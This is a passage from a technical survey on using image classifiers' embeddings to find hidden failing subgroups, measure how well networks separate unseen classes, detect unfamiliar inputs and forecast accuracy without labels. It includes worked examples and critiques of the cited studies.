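GEORGE also found a subgroup of skin lesions that the researchers hadn't labelled in advance. It split the harmless lesions without a patch into two groups, and at least 77% of the lesions in one group had required a biopsy. The network's AUC for telling malignant lesions from harmless ones (0.5 is no better than guessing) was 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the harmless ones had required a biopsy. A hospital that relied on the overall figure would overestimate the network's performance on the most difficult cases.

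### Clusters from another network's embeddings

Searching another network's embeddings sometimes works better than searching the classifier's own. Sohoni and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with embeddings from BiT, an image network trained on a very large, general dataset. The precision for blond men rose from 0.14 to 0.93, although recall fell to 0.68, and the worst subgroup's accuracy after retraining reached 87.3%. On the other datasets, the classifier's own embeddings worked better.

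Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, compared the options on a larger scale. They created 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known subgroup on which a model failed. Some subgroups were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and some were exceptions to a spurious association. The main measure was precision at 10, the share of a cluster's ten most typical members that belong to the true subgroup.

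The Domino method uses embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, or from similar networks. It clusters inputs that have similar embeddings, true labels and classifier predictions. To describe a cluster, it averages the members' embeddings, subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class, and finds the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. For a cluster of misclassified images of dogs in snow, subtracting the average dog embedding should leave something close to the embedding of "snow".

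Domino found the true subgroup in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first correctly named the subgroup in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of failure.

Domino's precision at 10 on classifiers trained on photographs was nearly 15 points lower when it used the classifier's own last-layer embeddings instead of CLIP or BiT embeddings. The gap was much smaller for subgroups involving spurious associations, probably because a classifier that relies on a pattern has to represent it. For these subgroups, Domino did worse than sorting the images by true label and prediction.

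CLIP's clusters help find where a classifier fails, but they don't show how the classifier represents its inputs. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that the classifier's own embeddings may be less useful for finding failures because they often suppress the irregularities that cause them. This is compatible with Sohoni and colleagues' reasoning. If a scanner fault makes some diseased lungs look healthy to the network, their embeddings will differ from those of diseased lungs that it recognises. But they may keep no trace of the fault and be mixed with the embeddings of lungs that the network missed for other reasons.

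### From a group of errors to a description

When a method selects images partly because they were misclassified, a cluster's error rate can be much higher than the classifier's error rate on all images of that kind. Suppose a cluster contains 20 images, 18 of which show dogs in snow, and the classifier gets 12 of the 20 wrong, an error rate of 60%. If the full dataset has 200 images of dogs in snow and the classifier gets 14 of them wrong, its error rate on dogs in snow is only 7%.

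*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested this inference with people. It found that a description can fit most of a cluster's images even when the model doesn't do badly on the full set of images that fit it. Different people also formed different hypotheses about the same cluster. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats clusters as a source of hypotheses, and tests each hypothesis by collecting all the examples that fit the description.

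Benchmarks that use precision at 10 can hide this problem because they score only ten images per cluster, which reveals little about the rest of the cluster or the subgroup. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that earlier work mostly relied on precision because recall depends on how one matches clusters to subgroups. *CB-SLICE* (2026) also measures how much of the true subgroup the matching cluster contains. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports that its method beats Domino on 886 public test cases, but according to *HiBug2* (2025), the field still has no standard way to evaluate such methods.

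Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, trained classifiers on artificial images so that they knew exactly where each would fail. How well methods for finding these failures worked depended on the number of failing subgroups and on the features that defined them. An analyst with a real classifier knows neither in advance. In medicine, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that even real differences between clusters may make no sense to doctors.

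### Clusters that may not exist

Kauffmann and colleagues used k-means to group positions within an image into eight clusters at each of several layers of VGG-16. For a street scene, some clusters at the deepest layer matched objects such as a streetcar and traffic signs. For a simple drawing of a spiral, the method still returned eight clusters at that layer, but they seemed meaningless.

Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, which is a serious problem when the failing subgroup is rare. Asking for more clusters helped find them but also produced spurious ones. They chose the number automatically with the silhouette score, which for each point is

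s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. For the one-dimensional embeddings 1, 2, 9 and 10, the clusters {1, 2} and {9, 10} have an average score of about 0.87. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are evenly spaced, the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4} still score about 0.47. The score isn't defined for a single cluster, so picking the number with the highest score always yields at least two. *CB-SLICE*, for example, considers between 2 and 20 when it applies this rule to older methods.

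### What two-dimensional maps distort

People often judge clusters by looking at a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, usually made with t-SNE or UMAP. A flat map generally can't preserve all the distances. For example, at most three points in a plane can be equally far from one another. If four embeddings are all 1 apart, placing them at the corners of a square with sides of 1 puts the diagonal pairs 1.41 apart. Ten classes at equal distances from one another require nine dimensions, so a flat map will make some of them look more closely related than others.

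t-SNE concentrates on preserving neighbourhoods. It gives each pair of points a weight based on their distance d,

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

and, after rescaling these weights, arranges the points so that pairs with large weights end up close together. With σ = 1, the weight is 0.61 at a distance of 1, about 10⁻²² at a distance of 10 and about 10⁻⁸⁷ at a distance of 20. The last two are practically zero, so the map hardly distinguishes between a cluster that is 10 away and one that is 20 away.

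t-SNE also adjusts σ for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. As a result, a tight cluster and a loose one can look equally large. If the user sets the number of neighbours very low, the map can show small clumps in data that have no clusters. UMAP links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and rescales distances according to how crowded the area is, so the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them are unreliable there too.

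The maps can still be useful despite these distortions. Sohoni and colleagues got better clusters by applying UMAP before clustering, and Plumb and colleagues' own method, PlaneSpot, uses a two-dimensional representation and often did better than its competitors. In both cases, the researchers could compare their results with known subgroups. Without such a comparison, a cluster on a map should at least also be visible in the distances between the original embeddings.

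### Checking whether a cluster is real

Repeating the whole procedure shows how much a cluster depends on chance. With a newly trained network in each run, GEORGE found the lesions that required a biopsy in 70% of runs, so a single run could easily have missed them. It split images of the digit 7 into two writing styles in 60% of runs. Clusters that appear in only some runs can still be real, but they are weaker evidence of how networks trained on the data generally represent it.

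Testing clusters on held-out data helps rule out patterns that exist only in the examples used to form them. If a cluster's high error rate disappears on new data, the original rate was probably a coincidence. Eyuboglu and colleagues formed clusters on one set of data and tested them on another. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) does the same with a version of Domino that can assign new medical images to clusters without knowing their labels.

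Comparing against an untrained network's embeddings shows how much of the grouping comes from the inputs themselves. In tests on photographs with simulated classifier errors, Domino's precision at 10 was 0.57 with CLIP embeddings and about 0.34 with embeddings from a network with random weights. Training therefore accounted for less than half of the score. Liu and Arık didn't make this comparison. It would be especially useful for their early layers, because Hanawa and colleagues found that random early layers preserve much of the similarity between images. Clusters based on colour and outline might therefore appear even in an untrained network.

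## Measuring how well a network separates classes it was never trained on

A classifier's accuracy measures only how well it labels inputs from its training classes. It always mislabels inputs from other classes, but its embeddings of them may still be useful. Suppose a network is trained to recognise the work of 15 calligraphers. If each new calligrapher's works form a separate group in its embedding space, clustering could sort them by calligrapher without retraining.

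In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) measured how well such groups form. They call the classes used for fine-tuning "seen" and the classes they held back "unseen".

### Fifteen classes to learn and five held back

They started with six image networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, and fine-tuned copies of each on two datasets. From CIFAR-100, they used 15 classes for fine-tuning and held back five flower classes: sunflower, tulip, orchid, poppy and rose. The second dataset contains greyscale images of Chinese characters by 20 calligraphers, and the network has to recognise who wrote each character. They used 15 calligraphers for fine-tuning and held back the other five.

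The test has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the network on images from the 15 seen classes.
2. Run images from the five unseen classes through it and store their embeddings at several layers.
3. At each layer, sort these embeddings into five clusters with k-means.
4. Measure how well the clusters match the true classes.
5. Use the result from the best layer as the network's score.

They illustrate their expectation with a network that has learned to distinguish stags from polar bears. If it relies only on the background (foliage or snow), it will confuse reindeer and grizzly bears photographed in similar surroundings. A network that also represents antlers and claws can separate the two new animals, even though it didn't need both the background and these body parts for its original task.

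### An index of agreement between clusters and classes

K-means doesn't match its clusters to classes, so we can't simply count how many images it classified correctly. Dyballa and colleagues instead use normalised mutual information (NMI), which measures how much knowing an image's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class. NMI is 1 if the clusters match the classes perfectly and 0 if the two are unrelated.

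The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the classes make up shares p₁ to pₙ of the images, the entropy in bits is

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

The mutual information is the entropy of the classes minus the average entropy that remains within the clusters. The usual normalised version is

NMI = 2 × mutual information / (entropy of the classes + entropy of the clusters)

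Take two classes of four images each, and suppose k-means puts three of the first class and one of the second in cluster A, and the others in cluster B:

1. The classes are equally large, so their entropy is 1 bit. The same is true of the clusters.
2. Within each cluster, the classes have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of about 0.81 bits.
3. The mutual information is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.
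4. The NMI is 2 × 0.19 / (1 + 1) = 0.19.

Six of the eight images (75%) are in the cluster that matches their class, but the index is only 0.19. It is low because random placement would get about half of them right, and a cluster with a quarter of its images in the wrong place leaves a lot of uncertainty about each image's class.

The index is easier to interpret as a share of correctly placed images. Suppose there are five equally large classes, each with its own cluster, and the misplaced images are spread evenly over the other four. An index of 0.04 then means about 35% of the images are in the right cluster, compared with 20% for random placement. An index of 0.26 corresponds to 62%, and 0.79 to 93%.

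The index depends on the pattern of mistakes as well as their number, so two networks with equal scores can fail in different ways. If k-means separates three of the five classes perfectly but mixes the other two half and half, 80% of the images are in the right place and the index is 0.83. If the same number of mistakes is spread evenly, the index is only 0.52.

### Flowers and calligraphers

On CIFAR-100, the six networks correctly labelled 92% to 97% of images from the seen classes. The index was 0.71 to 0.84 for these classes but only 0.04 to 0.26 for the flowers. If mistakes were spread evenly, these values would mean that about 86% to 93% of images from the seen classes and 35% to 62% of flower images were in the right cluster.

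Novelty probably accounts for only part of the gap, because the unseen classes are all flowers, while the rest of CIFAR-100 ranges from animals to vehicles and furniture. At 32 by 32 pixels, a rose is harder to tell from a poppy than from a bus, and some of this difficulty would remain even if the network had trained on flowers. Fine-tuning another copy of each network on the flowers and measuring the index again would show how much.

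Calligraphy is a fairer comparison because the seen and unseen classes are of the same kind. A companion paper, *Zero-Shot Generalization Across Architectures for Visual Classification* (Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker, 2024), reports these results and adds a seventh network, ResNet50.

| Network | Accuracy, seen calligraphers | Index, seen | Index, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
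| ViT | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Swin | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| PViT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| CvT | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| PoolFormer | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Every network separates the calligraphers it trained on better than the new ones, but the gap is only 0.12 to 0.29. Gerritz and colleagues suggest that the index measures how far a network has learned a general "language" of stroke patterns that also describes new calligraphers. A simpler explanation may be that the networks separate new calligraphers by contrast or line thickness rather than style, since a calligrapher's images may share these traits if they all come from the same printed source.

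The table also shows that equally accurate networks can differ widely in how well they separate new classes. PoolFormer and ConvNeXt V2 are equally accurate on seen calligraphers, but their indices for unseen ones are 0.79 and 0.63. Gerritz and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor predictor of this separation. However, their evidence comes only from very accurate networks, six of which have accuracies within a percentage point of one another. Accuracy could hardly have predicted much within such a narrow range, and it might still distinguish a good network from a bad one.

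### The best layer is often not the last

The layer that worked best on new classes varied between networks. It was somewhere in the middle for ViT, PViT and PoolFormer, and the last layer for Swin. Early layers might be expected to work best because they represent general features such as edges and colours, and the last layers because they are closest to a decision about what the image shows, but neither expectation held in general.

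In an example from ViT, the index for unseen classes was 0.24 at the first layer, 0.69 at the seventh and 0.53 at the twelfth, which is the last. If mistakes are spread evenly, these values correspond to about 60%, 89% and 81% of images being in the right cluster. Using only the last layer would then misplace nearly twice as many images as using the seventh.

The best layer for a given network was usually the same on both datasets. Dyballa and colleagues take this as a sign that the best layer depends mainly on the network's design. If so, a user could find that layer on one labelled dataset and use it on another without labels. But all copies of a network started from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining could equally explain the agreement. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the test with the same design but different pretraining.

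Choosing the best layer also requires the true labels of the unseen classes, which a user with an unlabelled collection doesn't have. The published scores come from the best layer, so they may be higher than a user would get. Choosing the best layer also favours networks measured at more layers. The researchers measured 13 positions in ViT but only three in CvT, and chance raises the highest of 13 values more than the highest of three.

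*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) supports the use of earlier layers in a related setting. It trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of different layers, using a few labelled examples from outside the training distribution. Over six datasets, the best earlier layer generally gave higher accuracy than the last layer. As with the index, this is a best case, because the comparison uses the earlier layer that performed best.

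### What happens during fine-tuning

Dyballa and colleagues also measured the index at intervals during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the seen classes rose almost steadily, and the index for those classes tended to rise with it. The index for unseen classes often levelled off, and in most networks it fell at least once.

The levelling off is unsurprising, because training doesn't reward the network for keeping a feature useful only for telling roses from poppies. After a certain point, training can improve the score on seen classes without helping with new ones, or discard features that new classes would need.

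The falls in the index are weaker evidence, because almost any fluctuating curve falls at least once and the researchers averaged only three runs per network. A final index well below its peak would be stronger evidence, because stopping earlier would then have produced a more useful network. Someone who wants to use a network on new classes could hold back a few labelled classes during fine-tuning and save the version that separates them best.

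### When a class is separable but not compact

The index depends on k-means, which works best when each class forms a compact, roughly round cloud. Suppose instead that one class has the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0), (9, 0) and (10, 0), and another has (0, 2), (1, 2), (9, 2) and (10, 2). The distances to the cluster centres are shortest when the four points on the left form one cluster and the four on the right form the other. Each cluster then contains two members of each class, so the index is 0, even though the second coordinate alone separates the classes perfectly.

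Dyballa and colleagues therefore used two further measures. The first, neighbour agreement, is the share of an image's k nearest images that belong to the same class, averaged over all images, where k is the number of images in a class. The second is a linear classifier, also called a linear probe. They left the network unchanged, trained a new final layer on the embeddings of 500 labelled images from the unseen classes, and tested it on 360 others.

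The linear classifier identified the flower correctly in 67% to 90% of images, compared with 20% for guessing. The embeddings therefore contain a lot of information about which flower a photograph shows, even when the flowers don't form clusters. With 360 test images, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so every network's result is clearly better than chance.

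For flowers, the low index means the clusters are poor, which matters to someone who has no labels and must rely on them. Someone who can label images can do much better with the same embeddings, as the high accuracy shows. Dyballa and colleagues compare the linear classifier to few-shot learning, in which a model learns a class from a handful of examples, but 500 images for five classes is about 100 per class, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would do with only five images per class.

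### Why the neighbour scores for seen and unseen classes aren't comparable

Neighbour agreement and the index rose and fell together from layer to layer, and they usually picked the same best layer. Dyballa and colleagues conclude that it was reasonable to expect the classes to form clusters. But the two measures are more alike than they seem, because k is as large as a whole class. An image therefore scores highly only if nearly all of its class is closer to it than images from other classes are. In the example with eight points, each point's nearest neighbour belongs to its own class, but with k = 4, only two of its four neighbours do, which is no better than chance. Neighbour agreement with such a large k can therefore miss the same elongated classes that k-means misses.

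In the CIFAR-100 table, neighbour agreement is lower for the seen classes than for the unseen flowers. This looks odd because the networks separate the seen classes well by both the index and the accuracy. Dyballa and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Part of the reason may be that the two scores have different chance levels. If the embeddings contained no information about class, about 1/5 of an image's neighbours would share its class with the five unseen classes, but only about 1/15 with the 15 seen ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because perfectly separated classes should score close to 1 however many there are.

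The value of k is a more likely cause of the lower scores for the seen classes. Gerritz and colleagues drew 500 images from each unseen calligrapher, so k was probably 500 for the unseen classes. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If they used these for the seen classes and left k at 500, at most 100 of an image's 500 neighbours could share its class, and even perfect separation would score only about 0.20. The reported values are close to this limit. This is an inference from the numbers, but it means the lower scores can't be read as evidence that the networks separate the seen classes worse. Comparing layers within either group of classes is still reasonable, because k and the chance level stay the same.

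### Three reasons for caution

Five classes are a small sample. There are 15,504 ways to choose five calligraphers out of 20, and five with very different styles would give a higher index than five from the same school. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, which shows only how much the results vary between training runs. Averaging over many different splits would show how much the choice of classes matters and whether the order of the networks in the table is stable.

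Pretraining also makes it uncertain whether the flowers were new to the networks. ImageNet-1k's classes include daisy and yellow lady's slipper, an orchid, although Dyballa and colleagues chose flowers because they found no flower species among those classes. Its photographs of bees and butterflies probably contain flowers too. Such overlap would make the unseen classes easier to separate, so it can't explain the low index, but it may explain part of the linear classifier's success. The calligraphy images don't have this problem, because ImageNet contains nothing similar.

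The scores also depend on how the embeddings are clustered. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) clustered 26 image datasets using networks trained only on ImageNet-1k. Most clustering methods, including k-means, gave the best results when the embeddings were first compressed with UMAP. Dyballa and colleagues describe applying k-means directly to the embeddings, so compression might have raised their index without any change to the networks.

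Lowe and colleagues also use adjusted mutual information instead of NMI, because it corrects for chance agreement. NMI can be misleading when there are many small clusters. If each of 100 images from five equal classes forms its own cluster, the NMI is 0.52, even though no two images are grouped together. The problem is minor when there are few clusters and many images. For 2,500 images in five classes, random clusters would have an NMI of roughly 0.002, so even the lowest flower score of 0.04 is probably better than chance.

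### Networks trained to bring a class together

The networks discussed so far learned to predict a class, and their embeddings formed clusters as a by-product. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing How Embeddings Generalize*, studied networks that learn from distances directly. These networks train on triplets, each containing an image, a second image of the same class and a third of a different class. The loss falls as the first image's embedding moves closer to the second's and away from the third's.

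They trained ResNet18 networks on photographs of cars and birds, and measured how often an image's nearest neighbour had the same class. They did this for the training classes and for new ones, both at the final layer, which has 64 outputs, and at the layer before it. Four ways of choosing the training examples gave these results for cars:

| Method | Final layer, training classes | Final layer, new classes | Layer before, training classes | Layer before, new classes |
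|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch All | 70.8% | 33.7% | 73.7% | 46.7% |
| N-pair | 96.7% | 53.1% | 85.5% | 74.9% |
| Semi-hard negative | 94.3% | 60.6% | 91.9% | 80.2% |
| Easy positive | 86.9% | 73.2% | 84.8% | 81.9% |

The second-to-last layer did better than the last on new classes of both cars and birds with all four methods. This agrees with the finding that the last layer is often not the best for new classes. However, the second-to-last layer has 512 outputs and the last has 64, so the earlier layer may do better simply because it can hold more information.

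N-pair, which compares each image with many images from other classes at once, was the best method on the training classes but only third best on new ones at the final layer. The easy-positive method uses one triplet per image and pulls the image only towards the most similar image in its class. A photograph of a car from the front therefore doesn't have to be embedded close to one of the same car from behind, so the class can stay spread out. Liu and colleagues found that the easy-positive method's embeddings preserve similarity better on new cars.

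The figures for training classes come from images the network was trained on, so they benefit from memorised images as well as familiar classes. This memorisation accounts for part of the drop between training classes and new ones. New images of the training classes would make a better baseline.

To see why an image's nearest neighbour can belong to the wrong class, Liu and colleagues plotted each image's similarity to the nearest image of its own class against its similarity to the nearest image of another class. With N-pair, new cars were less similar to their nearest same-class images than training cars were to theirs, so the new classes had spread out. With Batch All, most images had a very similar image in their own class and an equally similar one in another, so the classes overlapped. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish these two problems. The plots also use the original similarities,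 so they avoid the distortions of two-dimensional maps.

### Predicting separability from the seen classes

All these measurements need labelled examples of the new classes. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs of poor generalisation using only the classes seen in training. They trained five kinds of image network from scratch on CIFAR-10, so pretraining could not have helped, and varied the training settings. They then used a linear classifier to measure how well the last hidden layer separated new classes, mainly from CIFAR-100. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed greatly in how well they separated the new classes.

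The best predictors measured how many dimensions the embeddings of each seen class occupy. A simple version is the participation ratio. If v₁ to vₙ are the variances of a class's embeddings along perpendicular directions,

participation ratio = (v₁ + … + vₙ)² / (v₁² + … + vₙ²)

Variances of 4, 4 and 4 give 144/48 = 3, because the class spreads equally in three directions. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102 ≈ 1.4, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. Chou and colleagues mainly use a related measure, effective dimension, which gives more weight to the images that matter most for separating the classes.

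Higher effective dimension went with better separation of new classes. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.95 for the five kinds of network, according to the Chou and colleagues conference poster, compared with 0.12 to 0.76 for accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is surprising at first, because their theory implies that classes with fewer dimensions are easier to separate from one another:

N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

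Reducing the embeddings to N random dimensions leaves an even chance that a linear boundary can separate the classes, so a small N means they are easy to separate. P is the number of classes, D is their effective dimension, and R is their spread relative to their centres. Ψ, called utility, is a value between 0 and 1 that falls when training compresses the classes more than necessary. With P = 2, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is about 11, and halving D would halve it.

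Compressing a class therefore helps with the task the network trained on, but it can remove variation that would help distinguish new classes. If every cat has almost the same embedding, the network has discarded differences in fur or posture that might have distinguished two unfamiliar animals. Chou and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since their experiment shows only a correlation. The rule also applies only to well-trained networks of similar accuracy, because networks with random weights have a very high dimension but generalise poorly. For noisy or blurred images of the original classes, accuracy was the better predictor.

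They then tried the measures on pretrained ImageNet networks that come with an older set of weights and a newer set that is more accurate on ImageNet. Across 14 network designs and nine new datasets, choosing by effective dimension and utility together gave the better set of weights in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy gave the better set in only 40.

Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 comparisons. The measures ranked the older weights higher for 13 of the 14 designs, and they beat this simple rule only because they correctly ranked the newer weights higher for the remaining one. Eight of the 14 designs also belong to the same family, RegNet. For the two largest networks, both vision transformers, the measures were right in only five of 18 comparisons. The results are good evidence that higher ImageNet accuracy can go with worse performance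 on new classes, but weaker evidence that effective dimension can identify the better network in general.

Lowe and colleagues found a similar drawback of specialisation without using a linear classifier. They compared networks trained with ImageNet labels to self-supervised networks, which learn from images alone, for example by giving two altered copies of a photograph similar embeddings. The networks trained with labels formed better clusters on images similar to ImageNet, while the self-supervised networks did better on very different images, such as microscope images and handwritten digits. Fine-tuning the self-supervised networks on ImageNet labels improved their clusters on images similar to ImageNet, but on the very different images it made them worse than both the networks trained with labels and the original self-supervised networks.

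For a collection without labels, Lowe and colleagues suggest the silhouette score, calculated after compressing the embeddings with UMAP. This score correlated strongly with how well the clusters matched the true classes. But they compared different networks and clustering methods, so the score may be less reliable for choosing a layer within one network.

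## Predicting errors on an unfamiliar dataset from its distance to the training data

A hospital that buys a new scanner may have thousands of scans from it but no labels for them, so it can't measure how accurately its network classifies them. It can still measure how far their embeddings lie from those of the training images. If greater distance reliably went with more errors, the hospital could estimate the network's accuracy before anyone labelled the new scans.

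### The distance to the k-th neighbour

The simplest distance score rates one input at a time. DkNN's credibility depends on the labels of an input's neighbours, but Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use only their distance:

1. Store the last-layer embedding of every training image, rescaled to length 1.
2. Compute the embedding of the new image and rescale it in the same way.
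3. Sort the training embeddings by their Euclidean distance to the new one.
4. Use the distance to the k-th nearest as the score.
5. Treat the image as unfamiliar if its score is above a threshold.

With k = 3 and sorted distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the score is 0.5. The user typically sets the threshold so that 95% of images from the known classes score at or below it. If 95 of 100 known images have scores of 0.7 or less, the threshold is 0.7. Setting the threshold this way requires no unfamiliar images.

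For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues set k to 1,000, roughly the number of training images per class. An image therefore gets a low score only if 1,000 training images lie near it, so a few odd training images nearby can't make it look familiar.

Without rescaling, the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar rose by 61 percentage points. Familiar images tend to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, and long embeddings can be far apart even if they point the same way. Suppose a training image has the embedding (10, 0), a new image of the same class has (20, 0), and an unfamiliar image has (6, 6). The new image of the same class is 10 from the training image, while the unfamiliar one is only 7.2 away and so wrongly appears more familiar. After all three embeddings are rescaled to length 1, the distances are 0 and 0.77, which puts the images in the right order.

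### Results on ImageNet

Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it on four collections of images whose classes don't overlap with ImageNet's. The table shows the share of these unfamiliar images that were wrongly accepted as familiar when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, so lower is better. ODIN is a refinement of the softmax score. SSD+ also uses distances, but assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution. The last two rows are for a network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls the embeddings of images of the same class together.

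| Training and score | iNaturalist (nature) | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax | 55.0% | 70.8% | 74.0% | 68.0% |
| Ordinary, ODIN | 47.7% | 60.2% | 67.9% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary, k-th neighbour | 59.8% | 68.9% | 78.2% | 10.9% |
| Contrastive, SSD+ | 57.2% | 78.2% | 81.2% | 36.4% |
| Contrastive, k-th neighbour | 30.2% | 49.0% | 59.2% | 15.6% |

The neighbour score clearly beat SSD+ on all four collections when it used the contrastive network, but with ordinary training it beat ODIN only on textures. Most classifiers already in use were trained the ordinary way, so they may gain little from the neighbour score unless the unfamiliar images are very different from the known ones.

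The search takes little compute. With the contrastive network, keeping a random 1% of the training embeddings and reducing k to 10 raised the average share of missed images only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

Even in the best row of the table, the score makes many mistakes. Suppose 900 photographs come from known classes and 100 are scenes from Places. The score flags 45 (5%) of the photographs from known classes and about 41 of the scenes. More than half of the warnings are therefore false alarms, and the score misses about 59 scenes.

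The score also uses only the last hidden layer. Adding earlier layers, as Meza De la Jara et al. and Gul et al. did, would probably improve it.

### Whether nearby images are classified correctly more often

A network can misclassify images even of classes it was trained on, so predicting its errors takes more than detecting unfamiliar classes. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested whether networks misclassify such images more often when the images are far from the training data.

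The study responds to Balestriero and colleagues, who argued that neural networks almost always extrapolate. They defined interpolation as classifying a point inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point. In a space with many dimensions, new points almost never fall inside this hull.

Bonnasse-Gahot trained simple networks of several sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten times each, and measured distances on embeddings instead of raw pixels. The last hidden layer of each network had 128 outputs. An autoencoder compressed them to between 2 and 16 numbers, and with 4 or 8 the networks classified about as accurately as before. In these small spaces, nearly all test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images. With 16 numbers, about half did, which made it possible to compare images inside and outside.

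Test images close to a training image were more likely to get the right label, both inside and outside the hull. A statistical model predicted whether an image would get the right label from its distance to the nearest training image and whether it was inside the hull. Distance contributed most to the prediction, and the effect of being inside the hull wasn't consistent across networks and datasets. The gap in distance between correctly and incorrectly classified images was larger for the more accurate networks. Some of the weakest networks, which had no convolutional layers and did poorly on CIFAR-10, didn't follow the pattern for every distance measure.

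One of the measures was the distance to the nearest training image of the correct class. It requires the label, so it can't predict errors in practice. It is also larger for many misclassified images almost by definition, since a cat that the network places among the dogs is far from the other cats. The ordinary nearest-neighbour distance avoids both problems, so it is better evidence. However, the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the study doesn't show that the relation between distance and error holds on a dataset from another source.

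### Measuring the distance between two datasets

To forecast accuracy on a whole dataset, Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, summarise all its embeddings by their average and their covariance matrix, a table of how much the entries vary, separately and together. They then compute the Fréchet distance between the new dataset and the training data:

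FD = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the average and covariance matrix of the training embeddings, μ′ and Σ′ are those of the new embeddings, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the entries of the embedding vary independently of one another, the formula becomes much simpler. Each entry then contributes

(m − m′)² + (s − s′)²

where m and m′ are its averages and s and s′ its standard deviations in the two datasets. An entry that averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, and 3 with a standard deviation of 2 in the new data, contributes 9 + 1 = 10.

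The Fréchet distance depends only on the averages and covariances of the embeddings. For example, one dataset's one-dimensional embeddings might be −1 and 1 in equal numbers, while another's form a single bell-shaped cloud. If the cloud also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the Fréchet distance between the datasets is 0, even though the first has two groups and the second has one.

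### Forecasting accuracy from altered copies

A distance of 10 says nothing about accuracy by itself, so Deng and Zheng first have to learn how accuracy changes with distance for the network in question. They do this with altered copies of labelled images:

1. Take labelled images from the same source as the training data that the network didn't train on.
2. Make many altered copies of this set. Each copy gets a new background, cut from a random photograph, and three of six changes, such as rotation or a change in brightness.
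3. Measure the network's accuracy on each copy. The labels are still valid because the objects haven't changed.
4. Compute each copy's Fréchet distance to the training data, using embeddings from the last hidden layer.
5. Fit a straight line to the accuracies and distances.
6. Compute the distance of the unlabelled dataset and read its accuracy off the line.

If the line is accuracy = 95 − 0.5 × distance, a dataset at a distance of 40 gets a forecast of 75%.

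The test networks were a digit classifier trained on MNIST and a ResNet-50 that sorted photographs into 12 classes. For both, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy across the altered copies was about −0.91, so more distant copies usually had lower accuracy. Fifty copies were enough to fit the line.

In the harder test, on five real datasets, Deng and Zheng compared the line's forecasts with two others. One came from a small neural network that received the average embedding and a summary of the covariances as well as the Fréchet distance. The other was the share of images with a softmax confidence above 0.7.

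| Dataset | True accuracy | Line | Small network | Confidence above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% | 10.1% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% | 43.6% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% | 93.3% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% | 90.2% |

The line's root-mean-square error was 9.9 percentage points on digits and 8.6 on photographs. The small network reduced these to 1.5 and 3.0. Confidence was the most accurate method on photographs, with an error of 1.5 points, but its error on digits was 18.1 points. Raising its threshold to 0.9 increased the errors to 7.0 points on photographs and 25.6 on digits, and there is no way to tell which threshold is right without labels.

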